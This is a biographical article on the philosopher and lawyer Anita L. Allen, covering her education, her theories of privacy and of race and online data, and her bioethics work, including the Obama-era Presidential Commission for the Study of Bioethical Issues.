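# Anita L. Allen: career of a philosopher, lawyer and privacy scholar

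## Training in philosophy and law, and teaching posts to 1998

Anita L. Allen is an American philosopher and lawyer who became known for her work on the philosophy and law of privacy. Philosophers had published only a few papers on privacy when she began working on it. She has also written on medical ethics, women's rights and the makeup of university faculties. She taught at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) from 1998 and, according to Penn LDI's *Anita Allen, PhD, JD*, is now professor emeritus of law and philosophy there.

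### New College and Michigan

Allen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2019), the fullest record of her dates and posts, lists a BA in philosophy, classics and literature from New College in Sarasota, Florida, where she studied from 1970 to 1974. In Penn Today's *Q&A with Anita Allen* (2013), she recalled that the experimental college gave no grades, and that each semester students had to design their own programme of work and find a professor willing to sign a contract for it. She had arrived intending to become an army doctor but soon drifted towards languages, literature and philosophy.

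Her main mentor was Bryan Norton, who taught analytic philosophy, the tradition that approaches problems through logic and the close study of language. Norton had written his dissertation on Rudolf Carnap, and he supervised Allen's senior thesis, "Rudolf Carnap and the Possibility of Metaphysics". Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who between the two world wars tried to hold philosophy to scientific standards. He argued that the claims of traditional metaphysics are meaningless, rather than true or false, because no observation could count for or against them. Allen's later subjects, which included abortion law and online data, were less abstract.

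Norton also helped her get into the philosophy department at the University of Michigan, where she studied from 1974 to 1979. A Ford Foundation fellowship for African American doctoral students paid for the first four years. The fellowship also mattered for admission. Allen told Penn Today that departments at the time would admit minority students who had outside funding but hesitated to give them departmental stipends. From 1975 to 1978 she was a teaching fellow in ethics, political theory and medical humanities.

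She had hoped to write her dissertation on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anyone can know them to be true, but she was left without a supervisor. In *Anita Allen* (2017), a long career interview for What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher?, she explained that William Frankena had retired, that Holly Smith was preparing to leave, and that she dismissed a third adviser after he made an unwanted advance. Her fourth choice, Richard Brandt, was a well-known utilitarian, a philosopher who judges conduct by its effects on people's welfare. He criticised the project heavily, and liked to say afterwards that he had never seen a dissertation improve so much between first and second draft.

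### The dissertation

The result was "Rights, Children and Education". Allen applied Thomas Hobbes's and John Locke's theories of parental authority to schooling and asked what they imply for the idea that a child has a moral right to an education.

Hobbes and Locke disagree about why parents may command their children. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that parental dominion rests on the child's consent, and that begetting the child is not enough. He was willing to infer this consent from the child's situation, because whoever keeps alive an infant that might have been left to die can expect obedience in return. He thought the resulting power was very wide. Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), made parental authority narrower and temporary. Parents have a duty to look after and educate their children, who cannot yet govern themselves by reason. Parental authority exists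 to serve that duty and ends once the child can reason.

Hobbes treats schooling as one of many matters under a parent's authority, while Locke treats it as much of the purpose of that authority. Allen argued for greater autonomy for children. Locke's theory supports that conclusion more readily, since authority meant to bring a child to reason should shrink as the child learns to reason, though Locke himself left parents firmly in charge until the child had done so.

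Allen described the work to *What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher?* as "a colorless work of necessity rather than passion". It still had a lasting influence, because in researching it she read Supreme Court cases on how far government may intervene in family life. The case that struck her most was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the Court sided with an Amish father whom the state had prosecuted for keeping his child out of school after the eighth grade. Allen came to read the case as in effect about "family privacy" and how the law should weigh a parent's choices against a state's interest in educating children.

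Sources differ slightly on when Allen finished her doctorate. Her CV lists her Michigan studies as ending in 1979, and most accounts give that year for the degree. In the 2017 interview, she said she completed the dissertation in 1979–80, when she was already teaching. The CV is more reliable, and the dates differ by months at most.

### Carnegie Mellon and the decision to leave

Allen went on the job market in 1977–78, when she had barely begun her dissertation and her fellowship was running out. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh hired her. In "Novel Thought", an essay in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Feminism and Philosophy* (2010), she recalled that the head of the programme asked her to give up the job after she had accepted it. She lists herself as assistant professor of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon from 1978 to 1981, and she taught ethics, logic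 and political philosophy there.

In the same essay, Allen wrote of "barely two uncomfortable years" at Carnegie Mellon, but her CV lists three. Her next post probably explains the difference. In 1980–81 she was an associate program director at the National Endowment for the Humanities, the federal agency that funds humanities research and teaching, where she worked on summer seminars for professionals and academics in law and health. The CV labels this entry "IPA", probably for the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow university staff who keep their university posts. If so, she taught for two years and remained a Carnegie Mellon employee for a third.

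She then went to law school. Allen has explained why on several occasions, all at least twenty-five years later, and her emphasis has varied.

The 2007 version is the harshest on philosophy. In *A challenge for philosophy*, a profile in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Carlin Romano attributed the move partly to how hard Allen had found it, as a black woman, to feel comfortable in the discipline. Allen complained to him of narrow methods, modest pay and prestige, and too little contact with the world, and said that in law she was in "a livelier, more hands-on world". These remarks need some care as evidence, because most of them explain why, in 2007, she could not recommend philosophy to other black women, and Romano connected them to a choice she had made around 1980.

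By 2013 Allen was explaining her decision to go to law school differently. She had just become Penn's Vice Provost for Faculty, the senior administrator responsible for faculty matters across the university, and she gave Penn Today almost entirely intellectual reasons. She had wanted to teach social and political philosophy, but realised that she knew a good deal about obscure philosophers of the 1920s and very little about banks, insurance companies or how government operated. She expected law school to fill that gap, and thought she might afterwards return to teaching philosophy or become a judge or a civil rights lawyer. She admitted to feeling somewhat unfulfilled by philosophy but did not mention her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, perhaps because a new administrator had little reason to bring them up when introducing herself in her university's own news outlet.

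Allen gave her fullest account of why she studied law in a 2017 interview with What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher? She repeated that she had needed a broader education than philosophy had given her. She had also lacked passion and direction at Carnegie Mellon, and did not trust her colleagues there to mentor her or recognise her worth. Another motive, which she had not mentioned in the 2007 and 2013 interviews, was "survival". She believed a law degree would make her less likely to face the trauma of a failed tenure bid. By her count, she was one of the first four African American women to earn philosophy doctorates in the United States, and the only one not refused tenure in the field. Joyce Mitchell Cook was refused it at Howard, Laverne Shelton at Rutgers and Adrian Piper at Michigan.

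Allen cannot have had that whole list in mind at the time. Piper left graduate school in about the same year as Allen and took a tenure-track job at Michigan around 1979, so Michigan almost certainly decided on Piper's tenure after Allen had started at Harvard. The fear may well have been real in 1981, but some of the evidence for it came later.

Still, the three interviews are compatible. In each of them, philosophy as Allen had encountered it was too narrow. The 2007 interview places the narrowness in the field's people and methods, the 2013 interview places it in what philosophy had taught her about institutions, and the 2017 account is consistent with both. She never presented the move as a loss of interest in philosophical questions. In 2017 she said that leaving philosophy had been the right way to find it again, and in 2022 she told The EDU Ledger, in *A Dynamic Thinker*, that she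 was still "very much a philosopher and a social theorist".

### Harvard Law School and the two degrees

Throughout her studies at Harvard Law School, from 1981 to 1984, Allen also worked as a teaching fellow in philosophy and political theory at Harvard College. She needed the money, and she used her doctorate to get special permission to teach more sections than law students normally could. She taught for Ronald Dworkin, Robert Nozick, Michael Sandel, Sissela Bok and Charles Fried, among others, so she heard rival positions on liberalism from the people who had developed them. Nozick defended a minimal state, while Sandel was a leading critic of the liberal picture of the self. Bok, who had written on secrecy, encouraged her interest in privacy.

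Allen liked the law school itself much less. In 2013 she said that fights over the politics of legal education had distracted students from learning law. In 2017 she called Harvard as a whole "an amazing experience" and limited her criticism to the law school's intellectual climate. The main dispute there was between liberal legal scholars and the critical legal studies movement, which held that legal reasoning is a form of politics. Allen stayed out of it. She felt that, with her analytic training, she wanted to draw distinctions that nobody else cared about.

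While Allen was taking Martha Minow's class on education law, the philosopher Carol Gould asked her for a paper on what children's rights imply for the rights of women. In her work for the class and for Gould, Allen combined the material of her dissertation with feminist arguments about the home, and privacy became the subject she most wanted to write about.

Biographies of Allen describe her as the first African American woman to hold both a law degree and a doctorate in philosophy, a combination she completed in 1984. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, makes this claim without qualification in *Anita L. Allen*. Allen's article *Ideas and Ideals* (2021) records that Cook was the first black woman to earn a doctorate in philosophy, at Yale in 1965, and Allen places herself third or fourth.

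EPIC offers no evidence for the claim and is not impartial, since Allen served for years on its boards. But there are few possible rivals. In her 2010 essay for the American Philosophical Association, Allen named only five other black women who had earned philosophy doctorates by the early 1980s: Cook, Shelton, Piper, Michele Moody-Adams and Georgette Sinckler. She mentioned no law degree for any of them. So the claim is very probably right, though this depends on her list being complete.

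### Legal practice, Pittsburgh and Georgetown

Allen had spent the summer of 1982 at Gaston Snow & Ely Bartlett, a Boston law firm, and the summer of 1983 at Milbank, Tweed, Hadley & McCloy in New York. A privacy bar did not yet exist, and over those summers she gravitated towards banking, antitrust and corporate litigation. After graduating she joined Cravath, Swaine & Moore, a Wall Street firm known for its punishing hours, where she worked for two partners, one of them the litigator David Boies. Her CV lists both summer jobs but not Cravath. The evidence for that job is her own later recollection. She recalled spending about a year in practice, which fits the gap between her law degree in 1984 and her first law teaching post in 1985.

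The hours were bad for her health and left no time for the philosophy book she was under contract to write. When the University of Pittsburgh's law school called about a tenure-track job, she took it and was an assistant professor of law there from 1985 to 1987.

She moved to Georgetown University Law Center in Washington in 1987 and stayed until 1998. Her first book, *Uneasy Access*, came out in 1988. In *Still Uneasy*, Allen describes it as the first book-length treatment of privacy by an academic philosopher. Georgetown gave her tenure in 1990, largely for her work on privacy. She also served as associate dean for research and scholarship, though the CV gives no separate dates for that post.

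Allen remained active in philosophy while working at Georgetown's law school. She joined the advisory boards of the journals *Philosophical Forum* and *Legal Theory*, and held offices in the jurisprudence section of the Association of American Law Schools. In 1998 she and Milton Regan published *Debating Democracy's Discontent*, an edited collection of essays prompted by a book by Sandel, one of the professors she had once assisted.

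Allen spent 1990–91 back at Harvard Law School as a visiting professor, while being considered for a permanent post. Barack Obama was then in his final year there and finishing his term as the first African American president of the *Harvard Law Review*. Allen attended the banquet marking the end of his term, and she believes that she and Derrick Bell were the only Harvard professors who did. She later described her visiting year as traumatic. When it ended, she returned to Georgetown.

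Allen left Georgetown partly because its law school is on Capitol Hill, away from the main campus. She told Penn Today that any work with another department meant 45 minutes in a taxi, which was isolating for someone who wanted to combine law with philosophy and gender studies. She also doubted that she could rise into university administration at a Catholic institution with a tradition of male clerical leadership. Penn had a single campus and a history of women in senior posts.

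Allen joined Penn's law faculty in July 1998, with a secondary appointment as professor of philosophy, although she spent that autumn in a visiting chair at Villanova University's law school. In her CV she dates her Henry R. Silverman professorship of law from July 1998, but in the 2017 interview she said that she received her endowed chair in 2004. She probably used her current title in the CV for all her years at Penn, as people often do.

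## What she has argued about privacy, and about race and online data

### Access or control

In her first book, *Uneasy Access* (1988), Allen had to define privacy before she could say what privacy women lacked. The best-known definition came from Alan Westin, an early scholar of privacy law. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), he defined privacy as the claim people make to "determine for themselves when, how, and to what extent" others receive information about them. Philosophers call this the control account.

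Allen defended the rival restricted-access account, which treats privacy as a condition rather than a power. On this account, a person has privacy to the degree that other people cannot observe her or find things out about her. Allen wrote in *Coercing Privacy* (1999) that privacy exists where people and information about them "are, to a degree, inaccessible to others". Westin's famous sentence contrasts with this view more sharply than the rest of his book does. Lisa Austin points out in *Re-reading Westin* that he also described four states of privacy (solitude, intimacy, anonymity and reserve), which sound much more like conditions.

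On the control account, someone who freely discloses everything about herself still has her privacy, because she decided what others would learn. On Allen's restricted-access account, she has given it up. Allen used the real example of Jenni, a young woman who trained a camera on her bedroom and let paying customers watch over the internet. Most people would say that Jenni chose to have very little privacy, which fits Allen's account. A control theorist has to say that she had plenty, or else explain how using her control over what others learned could destroy that control.

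A castaway whom nobody can observe is a harder case. He has almost complete privacy by Allen's definition but only partial privacy by Westin's, since nobody learns anything about him against his will but he cannot tell anyone anything either. The philosopher Julie Inness, who defended the control account, used this case to argue against accounts like Allen's. People speak of enjoying their privacy, she argued, so it is strange to say that a shipwreck forces privacy on someone. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, replied that privacy covers only some information, and that a rescuer who sees Robinson Crusoe's beard does not reduce his privacy. That addresses the rescue, but not whether Crusoe had privacy before it. Allen can say that he did and that it was bad for him, because her definition does not imply that privacy is good.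 Much of her book concerns people who had privacy they did not want.

The choice of definition has practical consequences. Macnish concludes that when an intelligence agency collects emails in bulk, nobody loses privacy until an analyst reads them, although the collection does other harm by leaving people vulnerable. Allen was more critical of collection in her later writing. In *Dismantling the "Black Opticon"* (2022), an essay on race and online data, she wrote that a company affects people's privacy interests whenever it reuses their data without consent and transparency. This resembles the control account, but it is compatible with defining privacy as a condition if consent is one of the rules that protect that condition.

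Allen and Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at Penn, addressed a similar problem in "Postmortem Privacy" (2024), where they challenged the common legal assumption that privacy ends at death. The restricted-access account makes this easier to argue, because a woman's letters can stay sealed after she dies, even though she can no longer make decisions. A theorist who defines privacy as control would have to rely on the wishes she left behind.

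In *Privacy-as-Data Control* (2000), Allen criticized the control account by describing its conceptual, practical and moral limits: privacy does not mean control, people may be unable to control data about themselves at all, and they should not always have such control. In her next two books on privacy, she developed the moral point. She argued that people sometimes owe others information about themselves, and sometimes ought to withhold it even when they would rather share it.

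### The wrong kinds of privacy

Allen argued in *Uneasy Access* that American women traditionally had too much of the wrong kinds of privacy, namely imposed modesty and isolation in homes where they looked after husbands and children. A housewife could be hidden from public life and still never have an hour alone. Women also had too little "private choice", Allen's term for the freedom to make one's own decisions about sex, marriage and reproduction. She defended abortion rights partly by arguing that children take up a parent's time and solitude, however fairly a couple shares the work.

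She also examined privacy outside the home. She treated sexual harassment as an invasion of privacy, and argued that catcalling does harm even when it falls short of harassment, because it interferes with a woman's chance to think in peace.

Her main feminist opponent was the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who held that privacy protects men's power over women and that feminists should distrust it even when it seems to help them. Allen replied that women need not accept the forms that privacy took in the past. She objected to the poor quality of women's lives in the private sphere, but saw no reason to give up the idea of such a sphere.

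Annabelle Lever, in *Privacy* (2013), a contribution to a symposium on Allen's work, admired the book but thought this reply incomplete. Lever argued that to answer MacKinnon, Allen needs to distinguish the right sort of privacy from the wrong sort, and give a reason to think that the law can protect the first without entrenching the second. The objection is fair because, although forced modesty is easy to condemn, a rule that keeps the police out of a house protects both a woman who wants to be left alone and a man who beats his wife.

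*Why Privacy Isn't Everything* (2003) supplies part of the missing test by arguing that people are accountable to others for much of what they do in supposedly private life. They may have to inform others, explain or justify themselves, or accept a penalty. A violent husband therefore cannot avoid scrutiny by saying his marriage is his own business. Allen had already listed "unaccountability" in 1999 among the features that made the old private sphere a bad model. On this view, privacy is the wrong kind if it frees people from answering for harm. The test works less well for privacy that mainly harms the person who has it, such as the isolation of a housewife whom nobody mistreats.

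### Requiring privacy of people who do not want it

By 1999 Allen had noticed an irony. Worthwhile forms of privacy were at last becoming available to women, just as Americans in general seemed to be losing their taste for privacy. Allen's *Unpopular Privacy* (2011) deals with what a government should do about that. "Unpopular privacy" is her term for privacy that law or ethics may require even of people who do not want it. Her case, which she began in the 1999 essay, runs roughly as follows:

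1. Privacy is a foundational good. It supports dignity, trust and reputation, and helps people keep their social, economic and political options open throughout their lives.
2. Many people undervalue it. They trade it for convenience, money or celebrity.
3. Free societies do not let people give up every foundational good, even voluntarily. A liberal government will not allow anyone to sell himself into slavery.
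4. Some forms of privacy resemble freedom in this respect, and are not mere options that people may take or leave.
5. Government may therefore sometimes require privacy, provided that it does so to support people's freedom and not to enforce a narrow morality.

The fourth step is the most doubtful, because someone who publishes an indiscreet memoir loses only some later choices, not nearly all of them as a slave does. Allen still made the comparison in 2022, on the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast *Common Law S4 Ep 13*, where she put privacy closer to the right not to be enslaved than to "optional liberties".

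Her examples support a weaker conclusion than the one she argues for. They include limits on what websites may collect from children, laws that make strippers wear thongs, professional confidentiality and the ban on insider trading. These rules show that the law already imposes privacy on people who might not want it. But confidentiality mainly protects clients and patients, insider-trading law protects other investors, and few of the rules force privacy on competent adults for their own good.

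Critics find the paternalism in Allen's argument hardest to accept. In his New Republic review of *Unpopular Privacy*, Eric A. Posner noted that the law shields children, but not adults, from websites that ask for their data, and that liberals and libertarians object to paternalism, or restricting people for their own benefit. Allen replies that she wants only a modest paternalism. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews account of the book, she holds that government can nudge or even coerce people into some privacy without the political domination that feminists and libertarians fear. In 1999 she had herself condemned the American military's "Don't ask, don't tell" policy, which required gay service members to hide their sexuality, as intolerant moralism.

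She has also opposed compulsory privacy in practice. In 2003 California voters rejected a proposal to stop public bodies from collecting data about race. Allen thought racial minorities in the United States had little to gain from such a ban, because officials would have been unable to direct services to the groups that needed them. She also thought that hiding race was largely futile.

Dissent's *Privacy and the Public Interest* instead criticized the book for stopping short of workable ways to protect privacy. Allen partly conceded the point on the 2022 podcast. Speaking about the core protections everyone should have, she said "we're not even close to understanding exactly what that right mix is".

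### A duty to protect one's own privacy

Allen then moved from what governments may require to what people owe themselves. In *Hiding Our Unpopular Privacy*, a short defence of the book, she had quoted a 1770 diary entry in which John Adams, later the second US president, called discretion "a duty and a virtue". She developed the idea in *An Ethical Duty to Protect One's Own Information Privacy?* (2013). She argued that if privacy matters to a person's freedom and dignity, and people have duties to themselves as well as to others, then carelessness with one's own information can be a moral failing. Such carelessness can also expose relatives and friends, who appear in the same messages and photographs. The duty is ethical and would not be enforced in court.

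Individuals can do very little to protect their own privacy, because companies gather data whenever people shop, search or see a doctor. This is a problem for the claim that they have a duty to protect it, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. In *Protecting One's Own Privacy in a Big Data Economy* (2016), Allen suggested that the duty might be better understood as a duty to join with others in pressing businesses and governments for stronger protection. This version answers the objection, but it is closer to a duty of citizenship than to a duty to be careful about what one reveals.

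Her later work on race gives more reasons not to put the burden of protecting privacy on individuals. In 2022 she argued that people who surrender their data may still care about privacy, because secure phones cost more, privacy policies are long and technical, and leaving a platform can cut people off from friends. Some ways of protecting privacy are also riskier for some people than others. In *Is Privacy Really a Civil Right?* (2025), Allen and Christopher Muhawe, a research fellow at Penn, warned that giving data collectors false information to confuse them, as some advise, could backfire on Black people, whom others already stereotype as dishonest.

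### The Black Opticon

Allen came late to the subject of race and privacy. She said on the podcast that for more than thirty years she had written about everyone's privacy or all women's, with the California proposal as one of the few exceptions. In the summer of 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, the International Association of Privacy Professionals asked her to run a workshop on privacy and race for its board, and she found she was poorly prepared. She then designed a course on the subject for Penn law students, and later wrote the "Black Opticon" essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*.

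Allen uses the term "Black Opticon" for three linked harms to African Americans online: discriminatory oversurveillance, exclusion and predation. The name refers to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

Her example of oversurveillance is Geofeedia, a company that sold police departments software for analysing social media posts and locations. In 2015 Freddie Gray, a Black man, died after being injured in police custody in Baltimore. During the protests that followed, police there reportedly used the software to find and arrest peaceful protesters with outstanding warrants. They concentrated on the mostly Black neighbourhood where officers had arrested Gray. Twitter, Facebook and Instagram stopped supplying Geofeedia with data after a public outcry in 2016.

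Allen illustrates exclusion with Facebook's advertising system, which for a time let advertisers use race to choose which users saw an advertisement. Facebook said it had built a system to catch discriminatory housing advertisements, but in November 2017 ProPublica journalists still managed to buy ones that excluded African Americans. In 2019 the federal housing department charged the company with violating the Fair Housing Act. Allen calls this kind of exclusion the "ban-opticon", a term she took from the scholar Didier Bigo.

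She illustrates predation, or the "con-opticon", with MyLife.com, which sold profiles of individuals. The federal government alleged that the company lured people into automatically renewing subscriptions with false information about their own and other people's backgrounds, including criminal records. The case ended with an injunction and $21 million in civil penalties. Allen explains that such profiles matter especially to communities of color, where a bad credit or criminal record often keeps people from getting a home or a job. But this is the weakest of her three examples, because she does not show that MyLife singled out Black customers, as advertisers on Facebook could. Her other examples of predation, such as payday loans and pyramid schemes aimed at people of color, fit the definition better.

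Allen concludes that rules written for everyone are not enough. She wants lawmakers to ask whether a measure would affect racial groups differently, whether it might make things worse for African Americans, and whether it would reduce each of the three harms. She also wants some laws to name the groups most at risk.

Lior Strahilevitz has argued that African Americans may be better off with less privacy for criminal records, because employers who can check an applicant's record have less reason to use race as a substitute for it. Allen said in 2022 that she disagreed, but did not explain why.

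### Three proposals and what became of them

Allen tested three reforms against this agenda. The Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act, which passed in 2021 and took effect in January 2023, forbids companies from processing personal data in ways that break anti-discrimination law. In the essay she called the act flawed but thought several provisions could reduce discrimination over time. She was harsher on the podcast. The act treats race as sensitive information but lets people consent to its use, and she asked why consumers should be able to waive a protection if it is so important. She also disliked the "dizzying array" of choices the act leaves to them, and the lack of any right for individuals to sue. Victims have to rely on the state attorney general, who may not be sympathetic.

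The Data Protection Act of 2021, a federal bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would have created an independent data protection agency. Allen considered it remarkably attentive to equity but unlikely to pass soon. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

She also supported a House committee's plan to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, a billion dollars for a new privacy bureau. She thought the bureau could help combat online fraud aimed at African Americans. The spending bill containing the plan stalled in the Senate, and Congress left the bureau out of the smaller act it passed in August 2022. Of the three measures she assessed, only the Virginia act is law in 2026.

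By 2025 Allen had become more pessimistic about such reforms. She and Muhawe judged that the movement to describe privacy as a civil right "may have peaked". Nineteen states had consumer privacy laws by that February, but Allen and Muhawe found none with exemplary protection against discrimination. In 2024 the House of Representatives had removed the civil rights provisions from its main federal privacy bill.

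Allen and Muhawe also found that privacy and civil rights had often conflicted. Hannah Arendt used the privacy of white families to argue against forced school desegregation, and Westin worried that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 required government to collect more personal data. They still endorse calling privacy a civil right, but as an aspiration American law has not yet adopted. They suggest that applying existing civil rights laws to privacy harms might be easier than creating a new right.

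Catherine Powell of Fordham University pursues a related idea in a new essay, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Powell on Online Double Consciousness* (2026). Powell borrows W.E.B. Du Bois's idea of "double consciousness", in which African Americans see themselves both through their own eyes and through those of a hostile society. She argues that digital surveillance now does something similar to everyone, and more severely to people of color. The abstract does not mention Allen, and Powell begins with a harm that all users share, whereas Allen begins with harms that fall on one group.

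### Her statements on AI

Allen has discussed AI mainly as a source of discrimination. In 2022 she wrote that algorithms and machine learning drive the Black Opticon and can perpetuate bias against groups. She cited Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor who searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement suggesting she had an arrest record. The advertisement disappeared when she searched for "Tanya Smith".

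In 2025 Allen and Muhawe wrote that automated decisions disproportionately harm the poor and reinforce racism, because the decisions reflect the biases of the people who create the systems. They praised the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) and the civil rights section of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, though they noted that the Blueprint was not binding. They called President Trump's decision to rescind the order unfortunate and said it was too early to judge his own measures, but that his priorities did not include strong new civil rights protections. They praised Biden's order for what it told federal agencies to do, but offered little evidence of what it achieved before Trump rescinded it.

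### EPIC and privacy awards

Allen also worked on these questions as chair of the board of EPIC, the privacy advocacy group. She had just stepped down when she recorded the podcast in 2022. Danielle Citron, a University of Virginia law professor and one of the podcast's hosts, succeeded her and said that EPIC was making the Black Opticon one of its two themes for the year.

EPIC had earlier given Allen its Lifetime Achievement Award, in 2015 according to her CV and 2014 according to some other accounts. The Berkeley Center for Law and Technology gave her its privacy award in 2022. The "Black Opticon" essay won a Privacy Papers for Policymakers award from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington non-profit, which also gave Allen a Career Achievement Award in 2026. The earlier winners of the career award listed in the Forum's announcement (2026) are all company privacy executives or practising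 lawyers.

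## Work in bioethics and on the presidential commission

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biological research, such as who may see a patient's records and when scientists may experiment on people. Allen came to the field through law. Soon after *Uneasy Access* appeared, she wrote about surrogate motherhood and compulsory HIV testing. In essays from 1990 and 1991, she compared commercial surrogacy with slavery, under which Black women had no legal claim to the children they bore.

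### Women in clinical trials, genes and medical privacy

According to her CV, Allen served in 1993 on a committee on the legal and ethical issues of including women in clinical studies. It was convened by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the federal government on health. Researchers had often left women out of trials, partly for fear of harming a fetus, so doctors had to prescribe drugs to women based on evidence mostly from men. The committee's report, *Women and Health Research* (1994), recommended that researchers presume even pregnant women eligible to take part. Excluding women to protect them had made the choice for them, much like the unwanted privacy Allen described in her first book.

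From 1994 to 1996, Allen advised the government on human genome research as a member of a national advisory council and a working group on the field's ethical, legal and social implications. The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, was then under way. She had been speaking about its privacy problems since 1991.

Allen's chapter "Genetic Privacy: Emerging Concepts and Values" (1997) separated four things that people mean by genetic privacy. Informational privacy concerns who learns a test result, and physical privacy concerns unwanted contact, such as a compulsory blood test. Decisional privacy is the freedom to choose whether to take a test or how to act on the result. Proprietary privacy concerns who owns and may use a person's genetic material. The distinctions are useful because a hospital that keeps a result confidential could still have taken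 the sample without permission. In "Privacy and Medicine", an entry for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Allen added associational privacy, which covers matters such as whom a dying patient wants in the room.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records to drug marketers. Allen commented on the case in "Commercial Speech Bruises Health Privacy in the Supreme Court".

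In 2005 Allen became an elected fellow of the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute in New York State. She chaired the fellows' council from 2009 to 2011, which gave her a seat on the institute's board.

### How the Bioethics Commission worked

President Obama created the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues in November 2009 through Executive Order 13521. He appointed up to 13 members to unpaid, renewable two-year terms and chose Amy Gutmann, a political theorist and the president of Penn, as chair. James Wagner, the president of Emory University, was vice chair.

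The commission could hold hearings, carry out research and recommend new laws or rules. It could not approve or stop research projects, and nobody had to follow its advice. Its predecessor under President George W. Bush had favoured discussion over consensus, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *President Obama's Bioethics Commission*, whereas Obama wanted practical policy options.

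Gutmann set the agenda. For a typical project, members questioned invited speakers at public meetings, gathered information with help from a professional staff, and then agreed on a joint report. This process makes it hard to tell what any one member contributed.

The White House announced on 7 April 2010, in *President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts, 4/7/10*, that Obama intended to appoint Allen and nine others. Her CV dates her service from 2009 to 2017, while most biographies, including Penn LDI's, give 2010 to 2017. The later starting date is right, since 2009 is the year Obama set up the commission. Allen told The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Obama to appoint prof. to bioethics committee* (2010) that she was "extremely pleased", particularly because Penn had been a leader in bioethics. Gutmann already headed Penn, where Allen taught, and from 2013 Allen served in her administration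 as Vice Provost for Faculty.

The commission studied subjects ranging from synthetic biology to anthrax vaccine trials in children and the American response to Ebola. Its work on Guatemala, genome sequencing and neuroscience shows how much its influence varied.

### The Guatemala experiments

In October 2010 Susan Reverby, a historian at Wellesley College, revealed that US Public Health Service researchers had deliberately exposed people in Guatemala to syphilis, gonorrhoea and chancroid between 1946 and 1948. The subjects included prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients. Obama apologised and asked the commission to establish what had happened and whether current safeguards would prevent a repeat.

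The commission spent nine months studying the history and reviewed 125,000 pages of records. It found that John Cutler and his colleagues had exposed 1,308 people, according to *Presidential Commission found gross violations in Guatemalan studies* (2015). The University of Virginia (2011) reported that the researchers had infected about 1,300, but "exposed" is the safer word because exposure does not always cause infection. Fewer than 700 people received any treatment.

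In *"Ethically Impossible"* (2011), the commission concluded that the experiments grossly violated both present-day ethics and the researchers' own understanding of the rules. The second finding answered the possible objection that the commission was judging research from the 1940s by standards the researchers did not have. There was good evidence for this finding, because Cutler and some of the same colleagues had asked prisoners for informed consent in a 1943 gonorrhoea study at a federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, but did not ask for it in Guatemala.

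The commission then reviewed the current rules. In PRI's *Human experimentation under review* (2013), Gutmann was confident that the Guatemala experiments "could not happen today" because volunteers must now give informed consent and review boards oversee research. The commission still wanted better public records of federally funded studies, and it asked the government to consider a system for compensating people injured in research. The United States did not adopt a general compensation scheme. The inquiry gave the Guatemalan victims an official account of what the researchers had done but no compensation, and in 2012 a federal court dismissed a lawsuit that victims had brought against American officials.

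John Arras, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, helped lead the commission's work on the case. Allen's own part in it is unclear.

### Whole-genome sequencing and privacy

The commission's 2012 report, *Privacy and Progress in Whole Genome Sequencing*, was much closer to Allen's field. Whole-genome sequencing reads nearly all of a person's DNA, and its price was falling quickly. Medicine could benefit if many people shared their genomes, but the privacy risks fell on those people. After holding four public meetings and making enquiries to 18 federal agencies, the commission considered how to reconcile the medical benefits with the privacy risks.

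To illustrate the gap in the law, Gutmann said in Health Data Management's *Presidential Commission Seeks More Protection for Genetic Data* that in many states a stranger could legally pick up someone's discarded coffee cup and have the saliva sequenced to look for a predisposition to disease. A hospital that held the same data would have had to follow federal health privacy rules. Allen's 1997 distinctions help to identify the wrong as a violation of informational privacy, and perhaps also of proprietary privacy, since the stranger has used someone else's DNA. Physical privacy is intact because the stranger never touches the person.

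The commission's main recommendation was "a consistent floor of privacy protections" for genome data, regardless of how the data were obtained. EPIC (2012) quoted with approval the commission's specific recommendations that nobody should sequence a person's genome without consent, and that police or security agencies should get access without consent only in exceptional circumstances. Allen was on EPIC's advisory board when it sent comments to the commission earlier that year.

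The report came out a year after *Unpopular Privacy*, but it only partly matches Allen's views. The commission relied mainly on consent, which leaves people free to give their genetic data away, whereas Allen had argued that the law should sometimes protect people's privacy even against their wishes. She also addressed the subject in her own lectures, including one on genome sequencing and privacy at Tel Aviv University that December.

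Alex Philippidis of *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News* had few objections to the recommendations, but called the report a small step because it had no framework for putting them into effect. Later events supported his criticism. Congress strengthened confidentiality for participants in federally funded research in 2016, and a number of states passed laws on consumer DNA tests, but by 2025 the kind of federal minimum protections the commission wanted still did not exist. In 2018 police in California identified a serial killer by comparing crime-scene DNA with profiles on a public genealogy website. A working framework would have had to settle questions such as whether a search like this counts as an exceptional circumstance.

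### Neuroscience and consent

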